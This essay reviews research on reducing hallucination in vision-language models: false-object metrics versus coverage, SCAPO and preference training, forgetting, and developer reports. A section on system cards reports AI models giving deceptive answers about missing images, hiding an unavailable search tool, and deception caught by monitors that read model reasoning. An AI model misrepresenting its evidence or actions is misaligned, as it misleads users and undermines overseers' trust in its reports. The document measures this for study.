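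## What is lost when unfaithful answers are reduced

A model trained to make fewer false claims may also mention fewer true details, get worse at other tasks, or become less likely to answer, as when models trained on false premises began to dispute about a quarter of the true ones. Most hallucination scores do not measure any of these losses.

### Fewer false objects without better vision

Suppose a model could describe the garage photograph in either of these ways:

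- **Long:** "Three people are packing suitcases into a black SUV. A bicycle stands to their left. A motorcycle is parked beside it."
- **Short:** "Three people are packing suitcases into a black SUV."

The photo shows objects from five COCO categories: people, cars, suitcases, backpacks and bicycles. The long caption names four of them plus a motorcycle, so its CHAIR is 20% and its coverage is 80%. The short caption has a CHAIR of 0% and a coverage of 60%. A program that deleted everything after the first sentence would improve CHAIR by the same amount without access to the photo, and it would delete the real bicycle along with the false motorcycle. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (2025) reports that CHAIR can fall substantially when outputs are cut short, and recommends publishing recall and length alongside CHAIR.

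Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, combine the two measures in a Caption Score. If $H$ is the share of mentioned objects that are false and $C$ is coverage, the score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Caption Score} = \frac{2(1-H)\,C}{(1-H)+C}$$

The long caption scores 80% and the short one 75%, so cutting the text no longer looks like progress.

### Eleven methods on one base model

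In September 2026, Long and colleagues compared eleven methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. VCD, OPERA and VTI change how the model generates an answer without retraining it. For DPO, mDPO, SymMPO and OPA-DPO, the researchers built preference data from the model's own answers, labelled by a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. GRPO, its variants DAPO and Dr. GRPO, and the researchers' own method, SCAPO, use reinforcement learning with a shared set of object labels. PhD is another set of questions designed to expose hallucination.

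| Method | Type | AMBER, Caption Score | COCO, Caption Score | AMBER, yes/no accuracy | PhD, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | n/a | 76.5 | 73.2 | 83.9 | 66.6 |
| VCD | Decoding | 76.5 | 72.7 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| OPERA | Decoding | 76.3 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 68.5 |
| VTI | Decoding | 47.7 | 50.2 | 85.9 | 65.4 |
| DPO | Preference pairs | 77.7 | 74.8 | 71.8 | 61.0 |
| mDPO | Preference pairs | 76.3 | 74.2 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
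| SymMPO | Preference pairs | 75.5 | 74.2 | 85.4 | 68.0 |
| OPA-DPO | Preference pairs | 67.8 | 72.2 | 85.4 | 67.3 |
| GRPO | Reinforcement learning | 69.9 | 66.5 | 83.8 | 66.6 |
| DAPO | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 51.8 | 83.1 | 64.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | Reinforcement learning | 68.3 | 65.1 | 84.1 | 64.5 |
| SCAPO | Reinforcement learning | 82.8 | 79.6 | 87.4 | 72.6 |

Only SCAPO and DPO improved AMBER's Caption Score. DPO raised it by 1.2 points but lowered yes/no accuracy by 12 points, so testing only descriptions would have made DPO look mildly successful.

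GRPO and its variants score low because their models say less. Even if the GRPO model had named no false objects, its score of 69.9 would imply coverage of only about 54%, compared with 64% for the untouched model. In a test that splits answers into single facts, the untouched model's detailed descriptions contained 41.6 facts on average, compared with 31.7 for GRPO and 24.3 for DAPO, although the facts GRPO and DAPO included were more often true.

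OPA-DPO's result is surprising because the method beat earlier ones on LLaVA-1.5 in the paper that introduced it. The difference could come from the newer base model or from replacing GPT-4V as the source of corrections.

### Labeling absence and rewarding each part of a sentence

Long and colleagues give two reasons why reinforcement learning made the model say less. Many objects in the images have no label, so mentioning them earns no reward, and mentioning one object that isn't there can lower the reward for a whole description.

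Their dataset, DOPA (Dense Object Presence and Absence), supplies the missing labels. They collected the objects that such models tend to mention and reduced them to 160 labels. Qwen3.6-27B then marked every label as present or absent in each of 5,000 COCO training images, for a total of 800,000 judgments. The researchers wrote stricter definitions for ambiguous objects, such as chairs and benches, and ran the model again. They checked 30 random images per label by hand and repeated the process until a new sample of 30 contained no errors.

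That check is fairly weak. A label wrong in 5% of images would pass about a fifth of the time. Nearly half of the labels apply to fewer than 100 of the 5,000 images, so for those labels a random sample of 30 will contain no photo of the object more than half the time.

SCAPO (Subsentence-level Credit Assignment for on-Policy Optimization) addresses the shared reward. It splits a description into clauses or similar parts and gives each one its own reward:

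$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it names any false object} \\ +1 & \text{if it names a new true object and no false one} \\ 0 & \text{if it only repeats true objects} \\ -0.1 & \text{if it names no labeled object} \end{cases}$$

An object is "new" if the description hasn't already mentioned it. In the long garage caption, the sentences about the people and the bicycle each receive +1, and the sentence about the motorcycle receives −1. Training then makes the first two more probable and the third less probable, whereas GRPO would treat all three alike. The small penalty discourages filler such as "It is a busy scene." The rule checks only objects, so "a white SUV" would also receive +1.

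The method mainly made the model describe more of each image. On AMBER, coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, while the share of false objects barely changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%. Because the trained model names more objects, these rates imply about 12% more false objects per description than before. On COCO images with DOPA-style labels, the share of false objects fell from 11.8% to 9.4%. Unfaithful answers on MMHal-Bench fell from 38 to 32 out of 96.

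Both parts of the remedy, the dense labels and the reward rule, seem to contribute. With the same reward rule but ordinary COCO labels, AMBER coverage reached only 66.1%. With the dense labels but a penalty on the whole description's false share, coverage collapsed. Rewarding the whole description's Caption Score raised coverage, but it also raised the false share to 17%. Whether a shared reward makes a model say less therefore depends on whether it counts true details.

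The same researchers built SCAPO and the labels used in some of these comparisons, which favors SCAPO. With DOPA-style labels on COCO images, SCAPO raised the Caption Score by 14.5 points, from 64.2 to 78.7. On AMBER, which other people labeled, the gain was 6.3 points. Most of the yes/no gain came from having the model write a description before it answered. This alone raised the untouched model's accuracy from 83.9% to 86.9%, and SCAPO added only half a point more. On Qwen3-VL, a newer model, SCAPO raised the AMBER Caption Score from 76.0 to 78.8.

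### The same pattern in decoding methods

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, a study from the same month. They tested six methods that change decoding (how a model picks its words) on three older 7B models. For LLaVA-NeXT, versions that made fewer mistakes also tended to mention fewer real objects. The share of descriptions with a false object correlated at 0.73 with recall, the share of real objects mentioned.

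That correlation comes from only seven points, the untouched model and six methods, and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Results from the other two models support it, however. The correlations calculated from the published tables are 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP. For example, the CEI method reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with a false object from 46.6% to 31.0%, while recall fell from 79.6% to 68.6%.

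Models sometimes make fewer errors without losing coverage. On AMBER, a method called AFTER slightly reduced LLaVA-1.5's errors and raised its coverage from 48.7% to 51.4%. With LLaVA-NeXT on COCO images, AFTER made descriptions a quarter longer but lowered recall, so length alone is a poor measure of how informative a description is.

None of the six methods improved general ability consistently. On MMStar, VCD raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy from 33.6% to 35.2% but lowered InstructBLIP's from 32.0% to 28.5%. MMStar has only 1,500 questions, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

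These results don't by themselves apply to tuning, as Fazli and colleagues acknowledge. Training can teach a model to use visual information it had been ignoring, so evidence about tuning has to come from trained models.

### What preference training does to coverage

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) describes CHAIR-DPO, in which a model answers each prompt twice and an object detector is used to calculate each answer's CHAIR. The answer with the lower CHAIR becomes the preferred one. Under this rule the short garage caption is preferred to the long one, and the pair gives the model no signal that the bicycle was worth mentioning.

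The table compares CHAIR-DPO with other training methods for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER. HALVA penalizes only the false phrases in an answer, MFPO compares images much as mDPO does, and REVERSE has the model check and resample its own text. At least the mDPO figures match those in the mDPO paper, so the rows probably come from separate test runs.

| Training | CHAIR | Descriptions with a false object | Coverage |
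|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 35.0% | 51.7% |
| HALVA | 6.6% | 32.2% | 53.0% |
| mDPO | 4.4% | 24.5% | 52.4% |
| MFPO | 4.1% | 22.5% | 55.7% |
| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 3.8% | 18.4% | 48.7% |
| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 3.0% | 14.7% | 46.6% |
| REVERSE | 4.0% | 10.2% | 26.9% |

REVERSE has the fewest descriptions with a false object, but it also mentions only about half as many of the real objects as the original model. A smaller $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the original, made CHAIR-DPO more accurate but less informative. This loss isn't inevitable, since HALVA, mDPO and MFPO reduced errors and kept or raised coverage of real objects.

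With $\beta = 0.2$, CHAIR-DPO cut the share of descriptions with a false object by more than half but lost five points of coverage. Its Caption Score would be about 63, below the original model's 66. The score is a harmonic mean, so when coverage is much lower than accuracy, gaining a point of coverage raises it more than removing a point of error, about twice as much for the original Qwen2.5-VL on AMBER. Whether the trade is a good one depends on the use. A person who relies on captions to know what is in a photo might well prefer the CHAIR-DPO model, so it is better to publish coverage and error than the combined score alone.

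### General ability after tuning

Compagnoni and colleagues also tested whether CHAIR-DPO harmed other skills. The table gives scores before and after training with $\beta = 0.2$. LLaVA-MORE-8B is similar in design to LLaVA-1.5 but uses a newer language model, Llama 3.1.

| Model | MME, perception | MMMU | ScienceQA | AI2D (diagrams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,474, 1,519 | 34.2%, 35.2% | 69.0%, 69.3% | 56.4%, 54.7% |
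| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 1,532, 1,413 | 39.4%, 36.8% | 76.3%, 74.2% | 61.8%, 59.0% |

The same method left the weaker model's ability about the same but made the stronger model somewhat worse on all four tests. The researchers consider this loss acceptable given the drop in hallucination. Changing $\beta$ had little effect on these results, although it clearly affected coverage, so ability and coverage don't necessarily decline together.

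SCAPO left general ability almost unchanged. Accuracy stayed at 53.8% on MMMU and fell from 84.8% to 84.4% on the stricter version of MMBench, another broad test. Long and colleagues don't report these scores for the other ten methods, so it's unclear whether SCAPO preserves general ability better than they do.

Preference training can even worsen the hallucination scores it is supposed to improve. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, trained InternVL3-14B on about 320,000 proprietary pairs. Plain DPO lowered its POPE score from 88.5 to 86.9, while their own method raised it to 89.2. They blame DPO's tendency to push down wording that the preferred and rejected answers share, such as the correct name of an object. Their loss is

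$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_w) - \alpha\, r(y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is $\beta$ times an answer's log ratio, as in the DPO loss. The factor $\alpha$ shrinks once the gap between the answers passes a target that grows with their length, so training stops pushing the rejected answer down.

Fixing $\alpha$ at 1 turns the method into plain DPO and returns the POPE score to 86.9, which is good evidence that the factor matters. The paper's explanation is less certain. In its measurements, the preferred answers' reward ended at about +2 under DPO and +10 under ACPO. A positive reward means that DPO still made those answers more probable than they were in the original model, which isn't the "collapse" the paper describes.

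Even ordinary visual instruction tuning can weaken a model's text skills. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Mistral did worse on most language tests after such training, especially on GSM8K (mathematics word problems) and ARC-Challenge (science questions). Studies of training to reduce hallucination mostly measure general ability with multimodal tests, so they could miss such losses.

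### Forgetting and how to limit it

Most of the detailed evidence on forgetting comes from teaching models new skills, and it may only partly apply to hallucination training. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, 2025) taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to solve jigsaw puzzles, which it could not do at all before.

| How the model learned | Puzzles solved | POPE | MMStar | MMMU |
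|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 86.2 | 62.8 | 51.3 |
| GRPO | 75% | 86.0 | 64.4 | 50.0 |
| Imitating bare answers | 80% | 16.3 | 0.0 | 22.4 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's reasoning | 78% | 74.1 | 59.1 | 46.1 |
| Imitating correct answers from the GRPO run | 81% | 83.1 | 60.4 | 48.8 |

Reinforcement learning preserved the old skills best but needed about 27,000 training steps, compared with a few hundred or a few thousand for imitation. Training on the GRPO run's correct answers damaged those skills much less than training on GPT-4o's, so much of the benefit comes from the data rather than the algorithm. The on-policy argument therefore applies to general ability too.

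The MMStar score of zero shows that apparent forgetting isn't always lost knowledge. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model was probably answering in the puzzle format. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*. After they trained LLaVA-OneVision to count, it assigned higher probabilities to number words in ordinary captions, and one caption became "There are 2 photos in the photo". This shift correlated at 0.84 with the loss on other tests, and some of the lost performance came back when the model next learned a different skill. Training on thousands of yes/no questions or refusals could plausibly cause a similar shift.

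Their simplest remedy was to train fewer parts of the model. They taught it five skills in a row and averaged the results over eight unrelated tests:

| Parts trained | Gain on the new skills | Change on the unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 points | −23.3 points |
| Attention blocks only | +24.9 points | −0.6 points |
| Two of the three layers in each MLP block | +30.5 points | −2.1 points |

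Training only the attention blocks also worked well for Qwen2.5-VL, whose other scores rose by 0.6 points, but LLaVA-NeXT still lost 7.7.

Another remedy penalizes drift from the original model. The usual measure of drift is KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each next token. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence on the new task reliably predicts how much a model forgets. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that more drift went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less forgetting on another, although each correlation used only six models. Zhu and colleagues found that a drift penalty reliably reduced forgetting in multimodal models, though the models sometimes learned the new skill less well.

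Developers can also mix general data into the training set. In experiments on text models, *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined such data with a light KL penalty. Forgetting fell more than sevenfold, and the models learned the new task just as well. The source of the general data can matter a lot. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a small Llama model to write code for chip design. Mixing in another model's pretraining data with the ordinary training loss caused more forgetting than adding no general data, perhaps because the model had to learn that unfamiliar text as well. With a KL penalty instead, this data worked as well as text Llama generated itself.

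A model that loses no abilities after one round of training may still lose some after several. Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, fine-tuned Janus-Pro-7B, which both generates images and answers questions about them. One run harmed none of the other abilities they tested. After three consecutive runs, the model had lost the skill from the previous run and had become far worse at predicting general text. Developers often apply instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning one after another, so testing each stage on its own could miss damage that builds up across stages.

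### Tasks that call for imagination

If someone asks for a story about the garage photograph, a dog that isn't in the picture is welcome. CHAIR would count it as an error. In Long, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *VOPE*, the researchers instead have the model write its text and then ask it whether each object it named is in the image. They report two error rates:

- **Hal-D:** of the objects the model says are present, the share that are absent.
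- **Hal-I:** of the objects the model says are absent, the share that are present.

A story can include a dog that isn't in the image, as long as the model can identify the dog as invented. Models often get this wrong. When Qwen2.5-VL wrote stories about COCO images, it labeled 30.2% of the objects it had named as absent from the image, and 35.8% of those labels were wrong.

The researchers also tested five decoding methods on LLaVA-1.5. None of them clearly lowered Hal-I, and VTI raised it the most:

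| Task and method | Hal-D | Hal-I | Named objects the model says are absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, standard decoding | 19.8% | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Captions, VTI | 9.3% | 38.9% | 3.1% |
| Stories, standard decoding | 19.6% | 13.6% | 8.1% |
| Stories, VTI | 12.1% | 25.5% | 6.4% |

For captions, the jump in Hal-I is misleading because the model wrongly denied about 1.2% of all the objects it named both without VTI (17.0% of 7.2%) and with it (38.9% of 3.1%). With VTI, it mainly stopped mentioning objects that it correctly recognized as absent, which captions should leave out. VTI did modest harm to stories. The share of named objects that the model made up and correctly recognized as absent fell from about 7.0% to 4.8%, and wrong denials rose from 1.1% to 1.6%.

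This test included no trained models. If developers applied rewards such as SCAPO's to stories, the rewards would penalize every invented character, so developers should use them only for requests for description.

### When faithfulness and ability rise together

Training on HalluciDoctor's corrected data raised MiniGPT-4's MME score and reduced its false claims, although the corrected answers were shorter. MFPO improved both accuracy and coverage on AMBER. SCAPO's descriptions covered more with a similar or lower error rate, and its general scores stayed about the same.

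Training on a model's own answers doesn't explain these successes, because CHAIR-DPO and GRPO also do this and both reduced coverage. Such data seem to protect general skills, as in the jigsaw experiment, but they don't stop a model from learning to avoid errors by saying less. SCAPO prevented this by rewarding each new object that the model correctly mentioned. MFPO and mDPO add an image comparison, which a shorter answer doesn't automatically satisfy. Even so, mDPO lowered the small Bunny model's coverage by eight points, so adding an image comparison doesn't guarantee that coverage is preserved.

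Part of the difference may come from how much room each model had to improve. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 were weak enough in 2023 that many kinds of extra training could raise their general scores. One method left LLaVA-1.5 roughly level but reduced the ability of the stronger LLaVA-MORE, and SCAPO produced smaller gains on Qwen3-VL than on Qwen2.5-VL.

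## What developers' reports show about models in use

Most training experiments on unfaithful answers use LLaVA-1.5 or another small open model. For newer models, much of the evidence comes from their developers. Developers of open models publish technical reports that describe the training in some detail. OpenAI's system cards cover a model's safety tests but include little about its training.

### RLAIF-V in MiniCPM-V

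Since 2024, the developers of MiniCPM-V, a family of small open models, have used RLAIF-V, a method in which open models check the claims in an answer. *MiniCPM-V* (2024) describes a set of 6,000 preference pairs from 3,000 images. The model being trained wrote the answers, and a larger open model scored them.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MiniCPM-V 4.5*, describe two uses of RLAIF-V. They check the claims in long reasoning examples before supervised training, and they run DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer has fewer factual errors. The pairs now include videos as well as images. The table gives their results on three hallucination tests:

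| Model | HallusionBench score | Object HalBench, descriptions with a false object | MMHal-Bench, unfaithful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 (8B) | 61.2 | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| GLM-4.1V (9B) | 63.2 | 12.3% | 22.9% |
| InternVL3 (8B) | 49.9 | 11.3% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 52.9 | 13.7% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 54.6 | 17.0% | 38.2% |

Yu and colleagues credit the RLAIF-V stage for the low rates of false claims. It probably helped, but the table can't show how much. Only MiniCPM-V and GLM-4.1V wrote out their reasoning before answering, so GLM-4.1V is the fairest comparison. On MMHal-Bench, the two differ by about three questions out of 96. The published ablations, which remove or replace one part of the recipe at a time, test the reasoning modes, a reward, the document training and the video compression, but none isolates the effect of RLAIF-V. The table also leaves out coverage.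 The larger Qwen model may have named more false objects than the smaller one because it described more.

A low rate of naming objects that aren't in the image is also weak evidence of good vision. After RLAIF-V training, LLaVA-1.5 made this error about as rarely as MiniCPM-V 4.5, but it gave unfaithful answers on MMHal-Bench about twice as often.

### Training on unreadable text

Another part of MiniCPM-V 4.5's training could encourage guessing. Yu and colleagues distort or hide text in images of documents and train the model to produce the original words. The model can still read mildly distorted text, but it has to infer completely hidden words from the rest of the page.

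They say that training a model to transcribe illegible text typically makes it hallucinate, which is another case of the supervision-perception mismatch. They vary the distortion so that the model learns when to read and when to infer. This may well work, but someone who photographs a smudged receipt also needs to know which words the model inferred. In their ablation, the model trained this way scored 51.4 on MMMU and 617 on OCRBench, compared with 49.0 and 576 when trained on text extracted by a separate program. Neither test directly measures how often the model presents invented text as something it read.

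### Filters in Qwen3-VL

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes several checks used to select data for supervised fine-tuning. The developers used about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only. An earlier Qwen model removed questions whose answers were hard to verify. Reward models then scored the answers for correctness, completeness, clarity and helpfulness. For visual tasks, they also checked whether the answer interpreted and used the image correctly.

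Scoring completeness as well as correctness could keep the filter from favoring answers that contain little information. However, depending on how the question filter treats unanswerable questions, it could remove examples that would teach the model to say when a question can't be answered from the image.

For the reasoning models, the developers also discarded mathematics problems that a text-only Qwen model could solve. This addresses a weakness of rewarding final answers, since a model can earn the reward without using the image. MiniCPM-V's developers similarly kept only science and mathematics problems that depended on the image. Such filters make the image necessary for the answer, but they don't check that each statement in the reasoning matches the image.

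The captions used in base training could still describe details that the model being trained can't detect. A fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model wrote captions for Qwen3-VL, whose smallest version has 2 billion parameters and a smaller vision encoder than the large versions. This problem could arise if the smallest version trained on the same captions, but the developers train the encoder too, so it could learn to detect some of these details.

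### Preference training in InternVL

InternVL's developers use mixed preference optimization (MPO), which combines a DPO-style comparison of two answers, a term that scores each answer separately, and the ordinary loss on the preferred answer. *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced MPO, reports that two InternVL2 models hallucinated less after this training.

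For the next generation, *InternVL3* (2025) compares seven model sizes with and without MPO. The average score rose for every size, by 0.5 to 4.5 points. This is good evidence that MPO helps with reasoning, but the seven tests cover subjects such as mathematics and logic and don't measure false claims about images.

*InternVL3.5* (2025) includes hallucination tests. The 2B model's combined score on HallusionBench, POPE and CRPE (a test about objects and their relations) was 2.6 points higher than the previous generation's, and the 38B model's was 1.0 point higher. The two generations differ in many ways, so these comparisons can't show whether preference training caused the gains. A one-point gain is also small given the label errors in POPE.

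Testing a model after each training stage would be more informative. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) does this for InternVL3.5 and reports separate scores after pretraining, instruction tuning, MPO and reinforcement learning. Outside researchers can run such tests only if developers release the intermediate models. Each stage changes both the data and the training method, so the scores can show when a model got better or worse but not exactly why.

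### Questions about missing images

OpenAI has tested how its models respond to questions about missing images. The test uses CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, with all the images removed. Someone who asks for the highest value in a missing chart should learn that there is no chart.

In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 gave a deceptive response in 87% of cases and GPT-5's reasoning model in 9%. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, has a less encouraging result. It separates prompts that demand a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", from prompts with more lenient requirements:

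| Models compared | Output requirements | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-5 | Not separated | 87% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |

OpenAI explains the increase partly by GPT-5.2's tendency to follow format instructions more strictly. A model told to output only an integer can't say that the image is missing without breaking that instruction. This fits the large gap between GPT-5.2's two scores. But when the format requirements were lenient, its rate was still 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's, so format instructions can't explain the whole increase.

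The GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 rows come from different documents, and OpenAI may have changed the prompts or the grading between them, so the rows don't prove that GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5.

GPT-5 probably improved in large part because OpenAI trained it on similar cases. The company removed important content, including images, from users' requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. It trained the model in the same way on impossible coding tasks and broken tools. Deception on the matching tests fell from 47% to 17% for coding and from 61% to 11% for broken browsing tools.

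On AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that a model should decline to answer, GPT-5 recognized 53% of them and o3 44%. The measures differ, but the smaller gain suggests that learning to report a missing image only partly carries over to other unanswerable questions.

A model that passes the missing-image test may still guess when an image is present but blurred. A missing image should be easy to detect because the model receives no visual tokens, but a blurred chart requires it to judge whether the tokens contain enough information to read a particular number. The test therefore shows whether a model reports an obvious gap in the evidence, but shows little about how well it sees.

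### Correct answers without an image

Models can sometimes answer a visual question correctly without the image. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study of this "mirage" effect. In the study, GPT-5.1 scored higher on visual questions when the researchers removed the images without telling it than when they told it to guess.

The researchers conclude that the effect isn't simple guessing. Another possibility is that an instruction to guess makes a model use the clues in the question less carefully. Either way, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the image, and the researchers warn that its written reasoning can't show whether it did. They caution that a model that relies on ordinary photographs may not rely on X-rays or pathology slides.

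### Deception and factual errors in ordinary conversations

The missing-image result for GPT-5.2 contrasts with its results in ordinary use. OpenAI used automated monitors to check the model's reasoning in a large sample of conversations from pre-release tests. The monitors found deception in 1.6% of them, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Questions about missing images are probably rare in ordinary conversations, so the overall deception rate can fall while this problem gets worse.

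A low deception rate also doesn't mean that answers about images are faithful. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. An answer that reports a motorcycle because the model misread the garage photograph is unfaithful but not deceptive.

OpenAI's general hallucination rates have a similar limit. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a language model with web access to check the claims in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. It reports that the share of false claims was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning model than for o3. Web access helps to check facts about the world, but it can't confirm details in a user's photo, such as the color of an SUV.

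OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports tests for related problems. In one, researchers took conversations with an earlier model, replaced the last reply with one from GPT-5.4, and automatically checked the new reply for deception. The "Vision" tests measure whether a model responds safely to disallowed requests that include images, not whether it describes images accurately.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which the search tool is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as Astra when both used maximum reasoning. Astra also made substantially fewer factual errors in conversations that users of earlier models had flagged. But these conversations were chosen because earlier models failed in them, so they may make a new model look better than a random sample would. OpenAI also doesn't say how many involved images.

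Some outside tests of recent closed models involve images, and GPT-6.1 Sol did very well on EvOrderBench's questions about video frames. OpenAI describes its training data only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell whether better vision, negative instructions or preference pairs about images produced such results.

### Medical answers and medical images

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested seven general models and four specialized for medicine. The median share of responses without hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Judging from the reported test statistic, the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of a general model with a medical one.

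This comparison seems to involve no images, since all seven tasks in the paper's benchmark, Med-HALT, are text. Three test reasoning, for example with made-up medical questions, and four require the model to match research papers with their titles or links. A model can fail those four without being any worse at reading X-rays.

The result also doesn't show that medical tuning causes hallucination. The general models include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is probably much larger than medical models such as MedGemma. Researchers would have to test the same model before and after medical tuning to isolate its effect.

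Step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. It may help less with medical images, since reasoning often lowers performance on tasks that mainly require visual perception.

In a separate part of the study, seven annotators with medical training checked answers about 20 published hospital cases. GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 24.6% when it put events in order and 18.7% when it interpreted laboratory results. The diagnosis prompt mentions images, but the results don't separate mistakes about images from mistakes about text.

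The researchers also surveyed 70 clinicians. Of those who answered, 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these hallucinations could harm patients. The survey doesn't show how often they occur or how many of them involve images.

The paper describes one method for medical images, chain-of-medical-thought (CoMT), which turns radiologists' reports into a series of questions about the type of image, the organs it shows, their size, the location of abnormalities, and finally what the findings mean. Each question includes the earlier answers, so an early mistake could cause errors in every later step. The paper reports that CoMT reduced "catastrophic" hallucinations by 38% compared with ordinary report generation.

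Radiology reports can also be poor target answers for a single image. One example report mentions an "improving" consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material. A radiologist can tell that it is improving only from earlier scans or other records, so if a model receives only the current X-ray, training on that word teaches it to guess about the patient's past. In the CoMT example, the answer about abnormalities is a better target because it leaves out "improving".

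### Descriptions for blind users

*MiniCPM-V* cites helping people with visual impairments as one reason to reduce hallucination. Standard tests are a poor substitute for evidence from such use. Object HalBench, for example, uses COCO photographs, most of which show their subjects fairly clearly. A blind person's photo of a medicine bottle may be blurred or cut off the label, and the person may have no easy way to check the model's answer.

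A useful test would include such photos and separately count correct answers, false answers, and requests for another picture. If the label is out of view, asking the person to turn the bottle is better than guessing the dose or refusing to answer. The test would also have to count unnecessary requests.
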